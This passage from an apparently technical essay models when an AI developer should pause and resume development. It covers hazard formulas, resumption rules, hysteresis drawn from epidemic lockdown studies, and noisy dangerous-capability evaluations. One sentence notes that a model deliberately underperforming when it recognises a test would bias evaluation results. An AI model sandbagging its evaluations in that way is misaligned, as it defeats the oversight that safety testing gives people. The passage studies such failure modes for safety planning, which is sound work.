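P(t) = e^(−d·t) · (1 − p(t)),   with p(t) = p₀ · e^(−r·t)
```

Waiting improves this as long as r·p/(1 − p) is greater than d. This is much the same as comparing m·A, the risk that another month of safety work removes, with w, the risk that another month of exposure adds. It is best to deploy when p has fallen to d/(d + r). In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, so the system should wait until its deployment risk is about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that would take nearly 40 years.

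Bostrom uses almost the same mathematics but recommends a much shorter wait. With the same starting risk and safety progress, the best choice in his basic model is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19 percent. Waiting does more harm in his model because he counts the life-years of people alive today, whose ordinary mortality he sets at 2.5 percent a year, 25 times Binder's background risk. He also assumes a successful launch would extend life expectancy to 1,400 years.

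Bostrom's optimal delays are those that give existing people the most life, not those that minimise the risk of catastrophe, and he explicitly sets aside the interests of future generations. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. Another objection is that in Bostrom's simplest model, an expected death rate counts the same however the deaths are distributed. Under that model, killing about 97 percent of people now would be acceptable if the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would agree to. For a simulation designed to find the lowest-risk threshold, Bostrom's argument about when safety research is most productive is more useful than his optimal delays.

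Binder adds a complication for anyone simulating several developers. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity does, so it will deploy at a higher p. At a background risk of 1 percent a year, the formula gives a threshold of 9 percent instead of 1 percent. Better safety research during a pause could then end the pause too soon, because a technique that lowers the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent would persuade that government to deploy when humanity as a whole should keep waiting.

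In both models, all of the AI's danger arrives at launch, and holding back an undeployed system is no more dangerous when the system is stronger. This is why neither produces a point after which pausing backfires in the way it does for Gan. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, stagnation leaves people exposed to it indefinitely, whereas progress can bring technical solutions sooner and make societies rich enough to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

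An earlier version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separates the risk in each period from the risk that a catastrophe ever happens. Acceleration may increase the first but typically reduces the second, partly because the world spends less time at each level of technology. Gan applies the same accounting to takeoff. Without safety research, the total hazard is a sum over levels of capability:

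```
H = ∫ h(F) · (months spent per unit of capability) dF + ∫ k(F) dF
```

Halving the speed doubles the first term, the state hazard, and leaves the second, the step hazard, unchanged. If nobody learns anything from the extra time, slowing down can therefore only increase the total risk.

Whether a pause lowers the risk depends on where safety comes from, so the economists' result doesn't rule one out. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, much of safety comes from growth, so stopping growth also stops that supply. In Gan's model, it comes from research that continues, and can even speed up, while capability stands still. If safety research needed ever stronger AI models to make any progress, m would be close to zero during a pause, and v would be negative from the first day. Anyone who programs a pause should therefore decide explicitly whether safety knowledge grows with time or only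 with capability, because the default in the code may determine the result.

The split between state and step hazard matters just as much. If all the danger came from training new models, w would be zero and any pause with some learning would help, even on the last day of takeoff. Gan assumes an even split, but nobody has measured it. If rushed steps are more dangerous than careful ones, slowing down also has a benefit that the formula omits.

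### Which results survive different assumptions

The hazard scale cancels out of the break-even equation, so a reader who thinks the AI Futures Project's 75 percent is far too high needn't reject the thresholds. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and a year's pause at the start cuts the hazard in the same proportion as before, the pause lowers the chance to about 4 percent and the three break-even points don't change. A month's pause at the start, however, avoids less than a tenth as much cumulative hazard as it would at 75 percent, which makes the commercial and political drawbacks of pausing harder to justify.

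The next table gives the break-even capability with one setting changed at a time. In the rows that change the length of takeoff, the productivity of safety research is refitted so that a one-year pause at the start still leaves a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In the last three rows, the chance of catastrophe at full speed stays at 75 percent.

| Setting | All compute to customers | Usual safety share | Research compute to safety |
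|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Chance of catastrophe 5, 10 or 25 percent | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Takeoff in 9 months | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Takeoff in 36 months | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| All hazard is state hazard | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Safety research half as productive | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
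| Safety research a quarter as productive | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

If the length of takeoff doubles to 36 months, the break-even dates move from months 15, 16 and 17 to about months 32, 34 and 35, but the capability levels at those dates rise by only 0.04 to 0.06. At least within this family of models, this is good evidence for writing the rule in terms of capability rather than date, because a modeller who is wrong about the speed of takeoff by a factor of two will still put the threshold in nearly the right place.

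In Gan's 36-month version, month 0 also remains the best start if knowledge lasts. If half of it fades and research becomes three times as productive, the best start is month 26.1, at a capability of 0.26, and waiting gains 6 percentage points instead of 3. If danger continues after takeoff, the limits rise because knowledge gained late can still reduce the risk.

The break-even point also depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's fit, safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard a month, which compounds to 64 percent a year. That is close to the 70 percent Bostrom assumes for the brief windfall after AGI arrives, and far above the 5 to 10 percent a year he assumes before then. If ordinary safety research during takeoff removed only 10 percent of the hazard a year, the break-even point with the usual safety share would drop to about 0.22. At that rate, moving all the research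 compute to safety would raise it only to 0.34, and a pause triggered at 0.5 with the model left in use would make catastrophe more likely in every version.

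## When development may resume

In the pseudocode for a pause, the resumption condition was still a placeholder. A modeller can end the pause after a fixed time, once safety research has produced a required amount of knowledge, or once an assessor expects the hazard after a restart to stay under a limit:

```
fixed duration:    months since the pause began >= D
knowledge stock:   S >= S_required
assessor's limit:  forecast hazard after resuming <= limit,
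                   at every capability up to the next threshold
```

If modellers knew how productive safety research was, they could choose D, S_required and the limit so that all three conditions ended the pause on the same day. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the choice of condition determines which outcomes change when research goes better or worse than expected.

### Three conditions compared

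Suppose a company pauses at the start of takeoff and moves its research compute to safety. When it resumes, it develops as fast as it would have without the pause and uses the usual 5 percent of its compute for safety. The limit is the risk ceiling in Gan's scenario, 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The knowledge requirement is 3.19 units, just enough to meet that ceiling at the fitted productivity. The table shows the results of applying Gan's equations to each condition. Peak hazard is the hazard in the last days of takeoff.

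| Productivity of safety research | Fixed 12 months: peak hazard | Knowledge stock: length of pause | Knowledge stock: peak hazard | Assessor's limit: length of pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fitted value | 0.85 | 34 months | 0.11 | 43 months |
| Fitted value | 0.13 | 17 months | 0.049 | 17 months |
| Twice the fitted value | 0.003 | 9 months | 0.010 | 4 months |

A pause of fixed length ends on schedule however productive research turns out to be, so any error in the expected productivity affects only the hazard. If research is half as productive as expected, takeoff ends at a hazard that would mean a 57 percent chance of catastrophe over a month. Using the assessor's limit instead keeps the hazard steady, but the pause may last anywhere from four months to three and a half years.

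The knowledge requirement falls in between. It makes a company with poor research wait longer, though not long enough, because its research will still be poor after the restart. Most if-then commitments resemble this condition, since they list the necessary safeguards in advance and don't require anyone to estimate the remaining danger.

Gan's proof also offers an argument for the plain fixed duration. It shows that if only total risk matters and the company returns to its old pace afterwards, the best pause is either none or one that uses all the time available. If the first month of a pause is worthwhile, the pause gets safer as it continues, because safety research keeps lowering the hazard of the halted model. A company that restarts as soon as its safeguards pass therefore gives up some safety for an earlier restart. That trade may be sensible, but a simulation that reports only the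 chance of catastrophe cannot show why.

### The assessor's error

Of the three conditions, the assessor's limit is closest to what policy proposals describe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal checkpoints at which a project may continue only if it presents a convincing affirmative safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next stage is safe enough. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, each covering a specific future period. It also points out that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimate of risk, which this kind of limit requires.

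The easiest way to represent the assessor in a simulation is to multiply the true hazard by an error factor. In the example above, each 3.7 months of pause halves the later hazard, so an assessor who underestimates the hazard by a factor of two ends the pause 3.7 months early. A tenfold error moves the restart by about a year. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe often differ by that much, so the choice of assessors could matter as much as anything the safety researchers do.

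Alaga and Schuett think that whoever decides when development may resume will need discretion, and they consider several candidates. If each developer decides alone, those whose models never failed a test will probably want to restart first. A vote among developers might break antitrust law. An outside auditor or a regulator could decide for all of them. A simulation with several companies can give each company its own condition for resuming if developers decide alone, or give them all one shared condition if an auditor or regulator decides.

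### The minimum length of a pause

Gan derives how long a pause must last to keep later hazard under a ceiling c. The derivation starts from λ(u), the hazard in month u of the path without a pause, which accounts for the protection from the company's ordinary safety research.

1. At a month when λ(u) exceeds c, the hazard has to fall by the factor λ(u)/c. Safety knowledge works through the factor e^(−S), so this takes ln(λ(u)/c) extra units of knowledge.
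2. A month of pause produces m units. Some of that knowledge may no longer work on stronger models, so let R(u) be the fraction that still does in month u.
3. A pause of δ months therefore gives m·δ·R(u) units of protection in month u, which must be at least the amount from step 1.

The pause has to be long enough for the most demanding later month:

```
δ_min = max over later months u of  ln(λ(u)/c) / (m·R(u))
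```

If no later month exceeds the ceiling, the minimum pause is zero. In the scenario, the most demanding point is the end of takeoff, when the hazard is 1.20 a month, or 24.3 times the ceiling. To offset that, the pause must yield 3.19 units, the natural logarithm of 24.3. With the research compute assigned to safety, each month of pause yields 0.186 lasting units, so the minimum pause is 17.2 months.

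The company has only 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan applies this deadline to every level of capability, since a rival could overtake the company at any of them. After a 12-month pause, hazard would stay under the ceiling only until capability reached about 0.80.

When the scenario includes rising productivity and fading knowledge, the minimum pause is 35.5 months. Fading knowledge alone would roughly double the pause, and the productivity gains come too late to help a company that pauses at the start.

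In that version, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8, at capabilities of roughly 0.38 to 0.57. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough lasting protection, and a later one starts after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling. A resumption condition can rule out triggers that would otherwise look reasonable, so a modeller should choose the two together.

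The example trigger of 0.5 would come too late to keep hazard under the scenario's own ceiling. At full speed, hazard passes the ceiling of 0.0492 at month 13.1, when capability is about 0.35. Once capability reaches about 0.48, even halting development doesn't bring hazard back under the ceiling immediately, because the state hazard of the model in use is already too high.

### When no pause is long enough

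The 17.2-month figure is based on development resuming at its old pace, with little compute for safety. Another policy might do better, so Gan also asks what would be unavoidable under any policy.

Before any safety work, the state hazard of the final model is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Lowering it to the ceiling takes 4.05 units of knowledge, or 5.8 halvings. If all compute goes to safety research at the fitted productivity, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months of learning. (The match with the minimum pause is a coincidence.) Takeoff may last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12-month deadline. The 17.2 months of learning are 0.57 of that maximum.

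If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no rule can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. A pause that waits for adequate safeguards will overrun the deadline however the company divides its compute, so the simulation needs another rule for what happens when the lead runs out. The company could restart anyway, as the escape clauses in some voluntary commitments would allow, or it could keep waiting and let the rival pass. Without that rule, the program will keep the company paused and report a reassuringly low hazard.

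Gan's *learn-then-replay* policy comes close to this bound. For the first 12 months, all compute goes to safety research and capability stays at 0. The company then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. Because compute has grown for a year, this takes only an eighth of the total, and the rest stays in safety research. The policy fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the first year produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months produce 2.78, which together are just enough. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that productivity and 2 percent at the fitted value.

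Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether another policy would work. Most of this range exists because the lower bound ignores step hazard, which doubles the final hazard on the replayed path.

What the company does after the restart matters at least as much as the pause itself. In this scenario, a year with all compute in safety isn't enough if the company then gives safety only the usual 5 percent during the replay. The policy would need a productivity of 1.08, which is more than the fitted value.

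However, learn-then-replay gives customers nothing for 30 months, which loses 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Investors would also have to keep paying for new compute during that time. If research is as productive as the fit suggests, a variant that learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39 percent of compute loses 4.1 percent of that value and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

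The bounds change less than the probabilities when the assumptions vary. Gan gets the same 0.57 and 0.69 when the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, provided that the ceiling falls in proportion. With a 36-month takeoff, the bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59. They change much more if knowledge fades. If half of it is lost over takeoff, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07.

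Meeting a monthly ceiling can also still allow a high total risk. Thirty months at exactly 0.0492 give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policies above do far better because they stay well below the ceiling for most of takeoff. A modeller who wants the resumption condition to limit total risk can give the company a budget of cumulative hazard and allow a restart only if the hazard forecast for the rest of takeoff fits within the remaining budget.

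### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

If a simulation uses the same hazard threshold for halting and resuming training, it can switch repeatedly between the two. In Gan's scenario, with a threshold of 0.0492, training would halt at month 13.1. Half of the hazard at that point is step hazard, which vanishes as soon as training stops, so hazard would fall to about 0.025 at the next time step and training would restart. The step hazard would then return and training would halt again. With time steps of a hundredth of a month, the company would stop and start every seven hours. Averaged over a month, the output would look like a company developing at half speed, even though nobody chose that policy.

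The assessor's condition avoids this by forecasting the hazard after a restart instead of measuring it during the halt. Noise in the assessments can still make a company switch back and forth between pausing and training. If a paused company is exactly at its limit and monthly assessments are equally likely to be slightly too high or too low, there is a seven-in-eight chance that at least one of the next three will permit a restart. The first assessment after the restart may well halt training again.

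Epidemic modellers met the same problem when they simulated lockdowns that start and stop depending on the number of infections. With a single threshold, simulated infections can stay near it, as in *On SIR epidemic models with feedback-controlled interactions and network effects* (2021), while the restrictions switch on and off endlessly. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, in which restrictions start at a high threshold and stop at a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the restrictions stay as they are, whether on or off.

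te Vrugt, Bickmann and Wittkowski (2020), in *Containing a pandemic*, tried many pairs of thresholds in a model adapted to Germany. They used unrealistically high infection levels to make the patterns easier to see. When a shutdown started at 6.5 percent of the population infected and ended at 1 percent, the model produced two shutdowns and no third wave. Ending them at 3.5 percent instead made the two shutdowns shorter and closer together, and a third wave followed with more deaths. Across all the pairs, the starting threshold alone determined the highest peak, while a higher stopping threshold meant more shutdowns but less total time in them. The number of shutdowns also changed in jumps, so a slight change in either threshold could greatly change the death toll. Anyone simulating AI pauses should therefore vary both thresholds and not rely on a single pair.

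Capability doesn't fall during a pause the way infections fall during a lockdown, so a rule that halted training at a capability of 0.5 and restarted it at 0.4 would never restart it. The lower threshold has to apply to something that safety research can reduce, such as forecast hazard. For example, training could halt when the forecast exceeds 0.0492 and restart when it falls below half that. The gap between the thresholds would add 3.7 months to the pause, and it would prevent training from repeatedly stopping and restarting as long as assessments rarely err by as much as a factor of two.

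*Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening* (2020) finds much the same trade-off between waiting time and thresholds. Infections fall exponentially in a severe lockdown, so waiting a fixed number of extra days reduces the chance of another outbreak as much as lowering the threshold by a fixed proportion. Waiting longer before reopening also reduced the total time in lockdown, because it prevented repeat lockdowns. Whether waiting longer would have the same benefit in AI development depends on the company's lead, since a company that waits too long may not get to use what it learned.

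Another remedy is a *minimum stay*, the shortest time a pause can last whatever the assessments show. *Assessment of event-triggered policies of nonpharmaceutical interventions based on epidemiological indicators* (2020) uses a minimum of 14 days between changes of policy. *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems with Memory* (2026), a mathematical paper on controlling networks, combines a minimum stay with separate thresholds and shows that the stay caps the number of interventions. With a three-month minimum, a 30-month takeoff could contain at most ten pauses. But a minimum stay can end at a bad moment. In *Testing lockdown measures in epidemic outbreaks through mean-field models* (2023), lifting a lockdown just after infections peaked produced a second, higher peak within days.

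*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for Austin, Texas, with two conditions for ending a lockdown. Lockdown would start when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions, used to smooth out noise, rose above a trigger. It would end only when that average had dropped below the trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60 percent of the beds available for them. Duque and colleagues added the second condition to prevent reopening while hospitals were still fairly full. An AI rule could likewise require two conditions that aren't prone to the same errors, such as a low hazard forecast and proof that the model's weights are secure.

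### The next threshold

An assessor can approve the rest of takeoff in stages. Suppose a company pauses at a capability of 0.3 and the next threshold is 0.5. With Gan's numbers, it needs only 4.2 months of safety research to keep hazard under the ceiling up to 0.5. It then has to pause again, for another 13 months if it wants to finish takeoff. The two pauses total 17.2 months, the same as a single pause at 0.3, because the final model needs just as much protection either way.

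Splitting the pause has advantages that its total length doesn't show. The assessor has to forecast only a short stretch of takeoff instead of all of it, and the second round of research can use stronger models and needs to stay valid for less time. But the company could use up a third of its lead on the first pause, then have to pause again with a more dangerous model and less than eight months left. The simulation should therefore subtract every pause from the same 12-month lead.

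### Catching up after a pause

Compute that accumulates during a pause and then speeds up development is known as a *compute overhang*. In Gan's equations, if a company pauses for 12 months from month z and then puts half its compute back into capability research, the end of takeoff moves by:

```
delay of the end = 12 · log₂(2^1.5 + 2^(z/12)) − 18
```

For a pause at the start, z is 0 and the delay is 5.2 months, so the rest of takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. The pause still uses the full 12 months of lead, because the company reaches the first new level of capability 12 months late, and a rival could overtake it there before it has made up any of the lost time.

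Researchers disagree about whether catching up after a pause adds risk. In Gan's example of an early pause in which safety research achieves nothing, catching up reduces risk. Waiting a year with the first model adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster takeoff afterwards lowers it by 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

That result assumes that a unit of progress is equally dangerous at any speed, but a hurried company may test less and notice problems later. Gan acknowledges that the catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. With the same numbers, the benefit disappears if doubling the speed makes each unit of capability about 55 percent more dangerous. Nobody has measured how hazard changes with speed.

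When safety research does work, speeding up to catch up after a pause increases the risk even on Gan's assumption. After a year's pause at the start, with the research compute used for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the company returns to its old pace and 20 percent if it speeds up, because the faster takeoff leaves nearly seven months less for ordinary safety research. Both figures are far below 75 percent, so the overhang is a reason to limit the pace after a restart, not to avoid the pause. A resumption condition can include that limit by approving both the restart and a share of compute for capability research.

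Such a limit helps only if somebody can still enforce it. The AI Futures Project worries most about an international agreement collapsing and leaving years of unused compute, which it compares to dry tinder. Growing compute also shortens the time each country has to respond if the other cheats, which limits how long such a pause can hold. If the agreement failed, development would resume whether or not the safeguards were ready, and probably as fast as the hardware allowed. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an international deal.

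## Missed alarms and false alarms

In the pseudocode for a pause, test(F) returned the company's true capability, so a company could fail to notice that it had crossed a threshold only by testing too rarely. Real evaluations also mismeasure capability. A modeller can represent this with a set of tests that sometimes fail to detect an ability, which produces only missed alarms, or with a score that is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, which can also produce false alarms.

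### Tests that can only underestimate

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat an evaluation as a way to find a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is. Their model has four parts:

1. Danger is a single scale, y, and the tests line up along it from mild to severe.
2. A sensitivity function, r(y), describes how well the tests at level y detect an ability that the system really has.
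3. A system whose true level is yₜ fails every test above that level.
4. The result of the evaluation, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test detects.

The chance that the result is no higher than some level y is then:

```
P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du, from y to yₜ)
```

For this to happen, every test between y and the true level has to overlook the ability. The integral adds up their sensitivity, much as cumulative hazard adds up monthly hazard. The same expression gives the performance of a trigger set at a threshold y*:

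```
bias                     = E[ŷ] − yₜ
crossing still undetected = exp(−∫ r(u) du, from y* to yₜ)
crossing never detected   = exp(−∫ r(u) du, from y* to the top of the scale)
```

The fourth measure is the detection lag, averaged over the crossings that the tests detect. If sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles about 1/k below the true value. The average lag, measured in units of danger, is also about 1/k, as long as the tests extend far enough above the threshold.

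In Bova and colleagues' examples, danger ranges from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The results correspond to sensitivities of about 2 for a strong set of tests and 0.5 for a weak one.

| Coverage | Strong tests: never detected | Strong tests: average lag | Weak tests: never detected | Weak tests: average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even along the whole scale | almost 0% | 0.5 | just under 10% | 1.5 |
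| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 | about 40% | 1.27 |
| Same, with the threshold well above level 6 | over 80% | about 1 | over 80% | about 1 |

In the second row, the weak tests get worse, but their average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 because most of the crossings they would have detected late now go undetected and drop out of the average. Reporting only the lag would make the thinner coverage look like an improvement. In the last row, the strong tests lose their advantage entirely because only coverage above the threshold can reveal a crossing.

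Putting all the effort above the threshold creates a different problem. Suppose sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and high after that. The strong tests still detect nearly every crossing, about one time step later than with even coverage. But when the true level reaches 5, the formula gives an average estimate of only about 1, so the company has had almost no warning. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between the current frontier and more severe dangers. They expect competition to discourage this. Developers would pay for good tests early on, then cut back, and the estimates would look accurate until capability exceeded what the tests could measure.

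The model is easy to add to a simulation. At the start of each run, the program draws a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Once capability passes the threshold, it adds up sensitivity as capability rises and triggers the pause when the sum exceeds that number. If Gan's full capability scale spans ten units of danger, the strong tests detect a crossing of the 0.5 threshold at a capability of about 0.55 on average, half a month late. The weak tests detect it at about 0.66, well over a month late, and they miss it entirely 8 percent of the time.

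Bova and colleagues also assume that test results persist, so repeating the same tests reveals nothing new about levels they have already covered. The results can change only with new tests or a more capable system.

This model has no false alarms because a system can't pass a test above its true level. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real tests can give false positives, and that working out r(y) from published evaluations is hard. Without false alarms, more sensitive tests and lower triggers will always look better in a model, since neither has a downside.

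### A score that can be wrong in both directions

The simplest way to add false alarms is to make the measured score equal to true capability plus a random error:

```
score = F + error,   error ~ Normal(0, 0.1)
```

With a standard deviation of 0.1, about two thirds of scores fall within 0.1 of the true value. This standard deviation is illustrative and doesn't come from a real evaluation. Suppose a company on Gan's full-speed path tests every month from month 12 and pauses when the score reaches 0.5. The true value crosses 0.5 just after the test in month 15.

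The outcome depends on whether the errors are *independent*, drawn separately for each test, or *shared*, drawn once for all tests in the run.

| Month | True capability | Chance that this score reaches 0.5 | First alarm this month, independent errors | First alarm this month, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 13 | 0.35 | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 14 | 0.41 | 18% | 17% | 12% |
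| 15 | 0.49 | 46% | 34% | 28% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 84% | 34% | 38% |
| No alarm by month 16 | | | 6% | 16% |

With independent errors, the company stops too early in 60 percent of runs. But more than half of these false alarms come in month 15, when capability is 0.49 and the true crossing is days away, so few people would object to them. The chance of stopping at a capability of 0.35 or below is 8 percent.

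A shared error makes early alarms less common (46 percent) and misses two and a half times as common. With independent errors, the company has five separate chances to get a high score. If every test has the same strongly negative error, the test in month 16 understates capability by as much as the test in month 12. The company then pauses only once capability has risen enough to outweigh the error, which in most of these runs happens at month 17, when capability is 0.75.

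Independent errors come from things like the choice of questions or luck in a particular attempt. Shared errors come from whatever stays the same between tests, such as poor prompting, or a proxy task that is easier than the dangerous one. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test would also cause a shared error, and that error could grow as the model became more capable. Most programs should include both kinds:

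```
once per run:   b = Normal(0, shared_sd)
at each test:   score = F + b + Normal(0, independent_sd)
```

If each kind accounts for half the variance, the chance of a miss at month 16 is 13 percent, much closer to the fully shared case than to the independent one. Most code defaults to a new random draw at every test, which would make the trigger look considerably more reliable than it is.

Running several evaluations helps only with errors that are independent across them. If the company averages three independent scores, the chance that the month 16 test misses the crossing falls from 16 to 4 percent, and the chance of a false alarm at 0.41 falls from 18 to 6 percent. If it instead pauses when any of the three scores reaches 0.5, it misses the crossing less than 1 percent of the time at month 16 but raises a false alarm at 0.41 nearly half the time. If all three evaluations had the same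 error, their scores would agree, and the company would learn nothing from the second and third.

Adding noise to the test can make a simulated takeoff look safer. Suppose the company pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute to safety and leaves the model in use. With perfect monthly tests, it pauses at month 16, and the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 63 percent. With noisy tests, the average chance is 54 percent if the errors are independent and 58 percent if they are shared. The chance falls because false alarms start the pause earlier, which is safer in this scenario. The noise thus acts like a lower threshold. A perfect test with its threshold at 0.4 would do better than either noisy test, starting the pause at month 14 with a 42 percent chance of catastrophe.

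A simulation that counts only catastrophes can't penalise false alarms, which delay services for customers, use up months of the company's lead, and make the next alarm less credible. The modeller has to put a value on these harms before the program can choose a sensible trigger.

### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the probability that capability has crossed the threshold, given the test results. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed one. The expected costs of the two choices are:

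```
pausing:     (1 − p) · C_F
continuing:  p · C_M
```

Continuing is more expensive when p·C_M exceeds (1 − p)·C_F. Solving for p gives the cost-weighted rule:

```
pause when  p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)
```

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should pause once a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should pause once the probability reaches 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to estimate how bad a catastrophe would be on its own. People who agree about the test result may still disagree widely about the ratio.

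To apply the rule, a company must convert the test score into a probability. Without any other information, a score of 0.5 means that capability is equally likely to be above or below 0.5. At a score of 0.37, the chance that capability is above 0.5 is about 10 percent, so a company that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should pause at 0.37.

Other information can change that a great deal. Suppose earlier progress led the company to forecast a capability of 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the test then gives 0.50. Combining the two gives an estimate of 0.43 and only a 5 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Under the nine-to-one rule, the company would continue, although it would have stopped based on the score alone. If the forecast is good, the company has avoided a false alarm. But a forecast based on past progress would miss an unexpected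 acceleration, and a company that trusts its forecast too much will dismiss the first sign of one.

The cost-weighted rule also treats each decision as final. If the company can run an independent test next week, the alternative to pausing now is to wait a week, rather than to miss the crossing. Near the threshold, capability rises by about 0.02 a week at full speed, so it rises little during a quick retest after a borderline score. It rises five times as much if the company waits for next month's scheduled test.

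Companies should decide how to weigh missed alarms against false alarms before they see the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to agree on capability thresholds when they design an evaluation, rather than argue about them once it is under way. Bova and colleagues describe what may happen otherwise: staff under a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives, then focus on justifying the dismissal. A simulation can include a probability that the company ignores an alarm. If it ignores one alarm in four, the proportion of runs with no pause by month 16 rises from 6 to 20 percent, even when errors are independent. This effect is larger than that of making all the errors shared.

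### What a safety margin buys

Pausing at 0.37 to protect a threshold of 0.5 means having a *safety margin* of 0.13. If the errors are normal and the company has no other information, the cost ratio determines the margin:

```
margin = σ · z,   where Φ(z) = C_M / (C_F + C_M)
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A test with twice the standard deviation needs twice the margin, so more accurate tests let a company develop further before it has to stop.

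Engineers who certify products against a specification have the same problem, and they call such a margin a *guard band*. According to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2012), acceptance limits can balance the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad item against the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation service UKAS, explains why a simple pass mark isn't a valid decision rule on its own. A promise to pause "if the model scores 50" is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't account for the error in the score.

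The next table uses the same five monthly tests as before and lowers the trigger. The danger threshold stays at 0.5.

| Trigger | No pause by month 16, independent errors | No pause by month 16, shared error | Pause by month 13, independent errors | Pause by month 13, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.45 | 1% | 7% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 2% | 40% | 31% |
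| 0.37 | under 0.1% | 1% | 54% | 42% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 0.1 of margin. With a shared error, this cuts misses from 16 to 2 percent. It also makes pausing at least two months before the crossing much more likely. Going from 0.40 to 0.37 prevents roughly one more miss per hundred runs and adds eleven pauses that early. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as pausing that early.

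These margins cover errors in the score but not the time between tests. Even with perfect monthly tests, the trigger must be at 0.42 to guarantee a pause by the time capability reaches 0.5. To have a 95 percent chance that a single noisy test detects a capability of 0.42, the company must lower the trigger by another 0.16, to 0.26. The full-speed path reaches 0.26 in month 11, about four months before it reaches the threshold.

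Developers don't usually express margins as differences in capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that nobody can run evaluations constantly, and describes safety buffers set in effective compute or months. A buffer in months is easier to explain, but its size in capability depends on the speed of takeoff. Three months before the 0.5 threshold, capability is 0.30 in the 18-month takeoff and 0.35 in the 36-month one. A company that expects the slow takeoff but gets the fast one would set its trigger at 0.35 and have about two months instead of three.

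Converting a margin back into time matters at high thresholds. *AI breakout time*, a forum post about enforcing an AI pause, argues that progress will speed up in the last stretch before dangerous capability, so a higher pause threshold leaves less time to react. On Gan's path, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to five weeks below a threshold of 0.5, but less than two weeks below 0.9.

### Pooling successive tests

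So far, the company has looked only at its latest score, ignoring the information in earlier ones. It could instead require two alarms in a row before pausing. In the five-test run with independent errors, this reduces the chance of an early pause from 60 to 9 percent. But because confirming an alarm takes a month, the company is still running after the month 16 test 59 percent of the time.

Statisticians have studied the general problem since the early days of industrial quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to detect a change in a stream of noisy observations as soon as possible without too many false alarms. A rule that uses only the latest observation is a *Shewhart chart*. The best-known rule that also uses earlier observations is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. It adds up the evidence that a change has happened and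 restarts from zero whenever the total turns negative.

The evidence from a score is the logarithm of how much more likely that score would be after the change than before it. If typical capability is 0.4 before and 0.6 after, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.1, the procedure is:

```
evidence = 20 · (score − 0.5)
W = max(0, W + evidence)
pause when W >= 4.6
```

A score of 0.55 adds 1 to W, and a score of 0.45 subtracts 1. The limit of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, guarantees an average of at least 100 tests before a false alarm if capability stays at 0.4.

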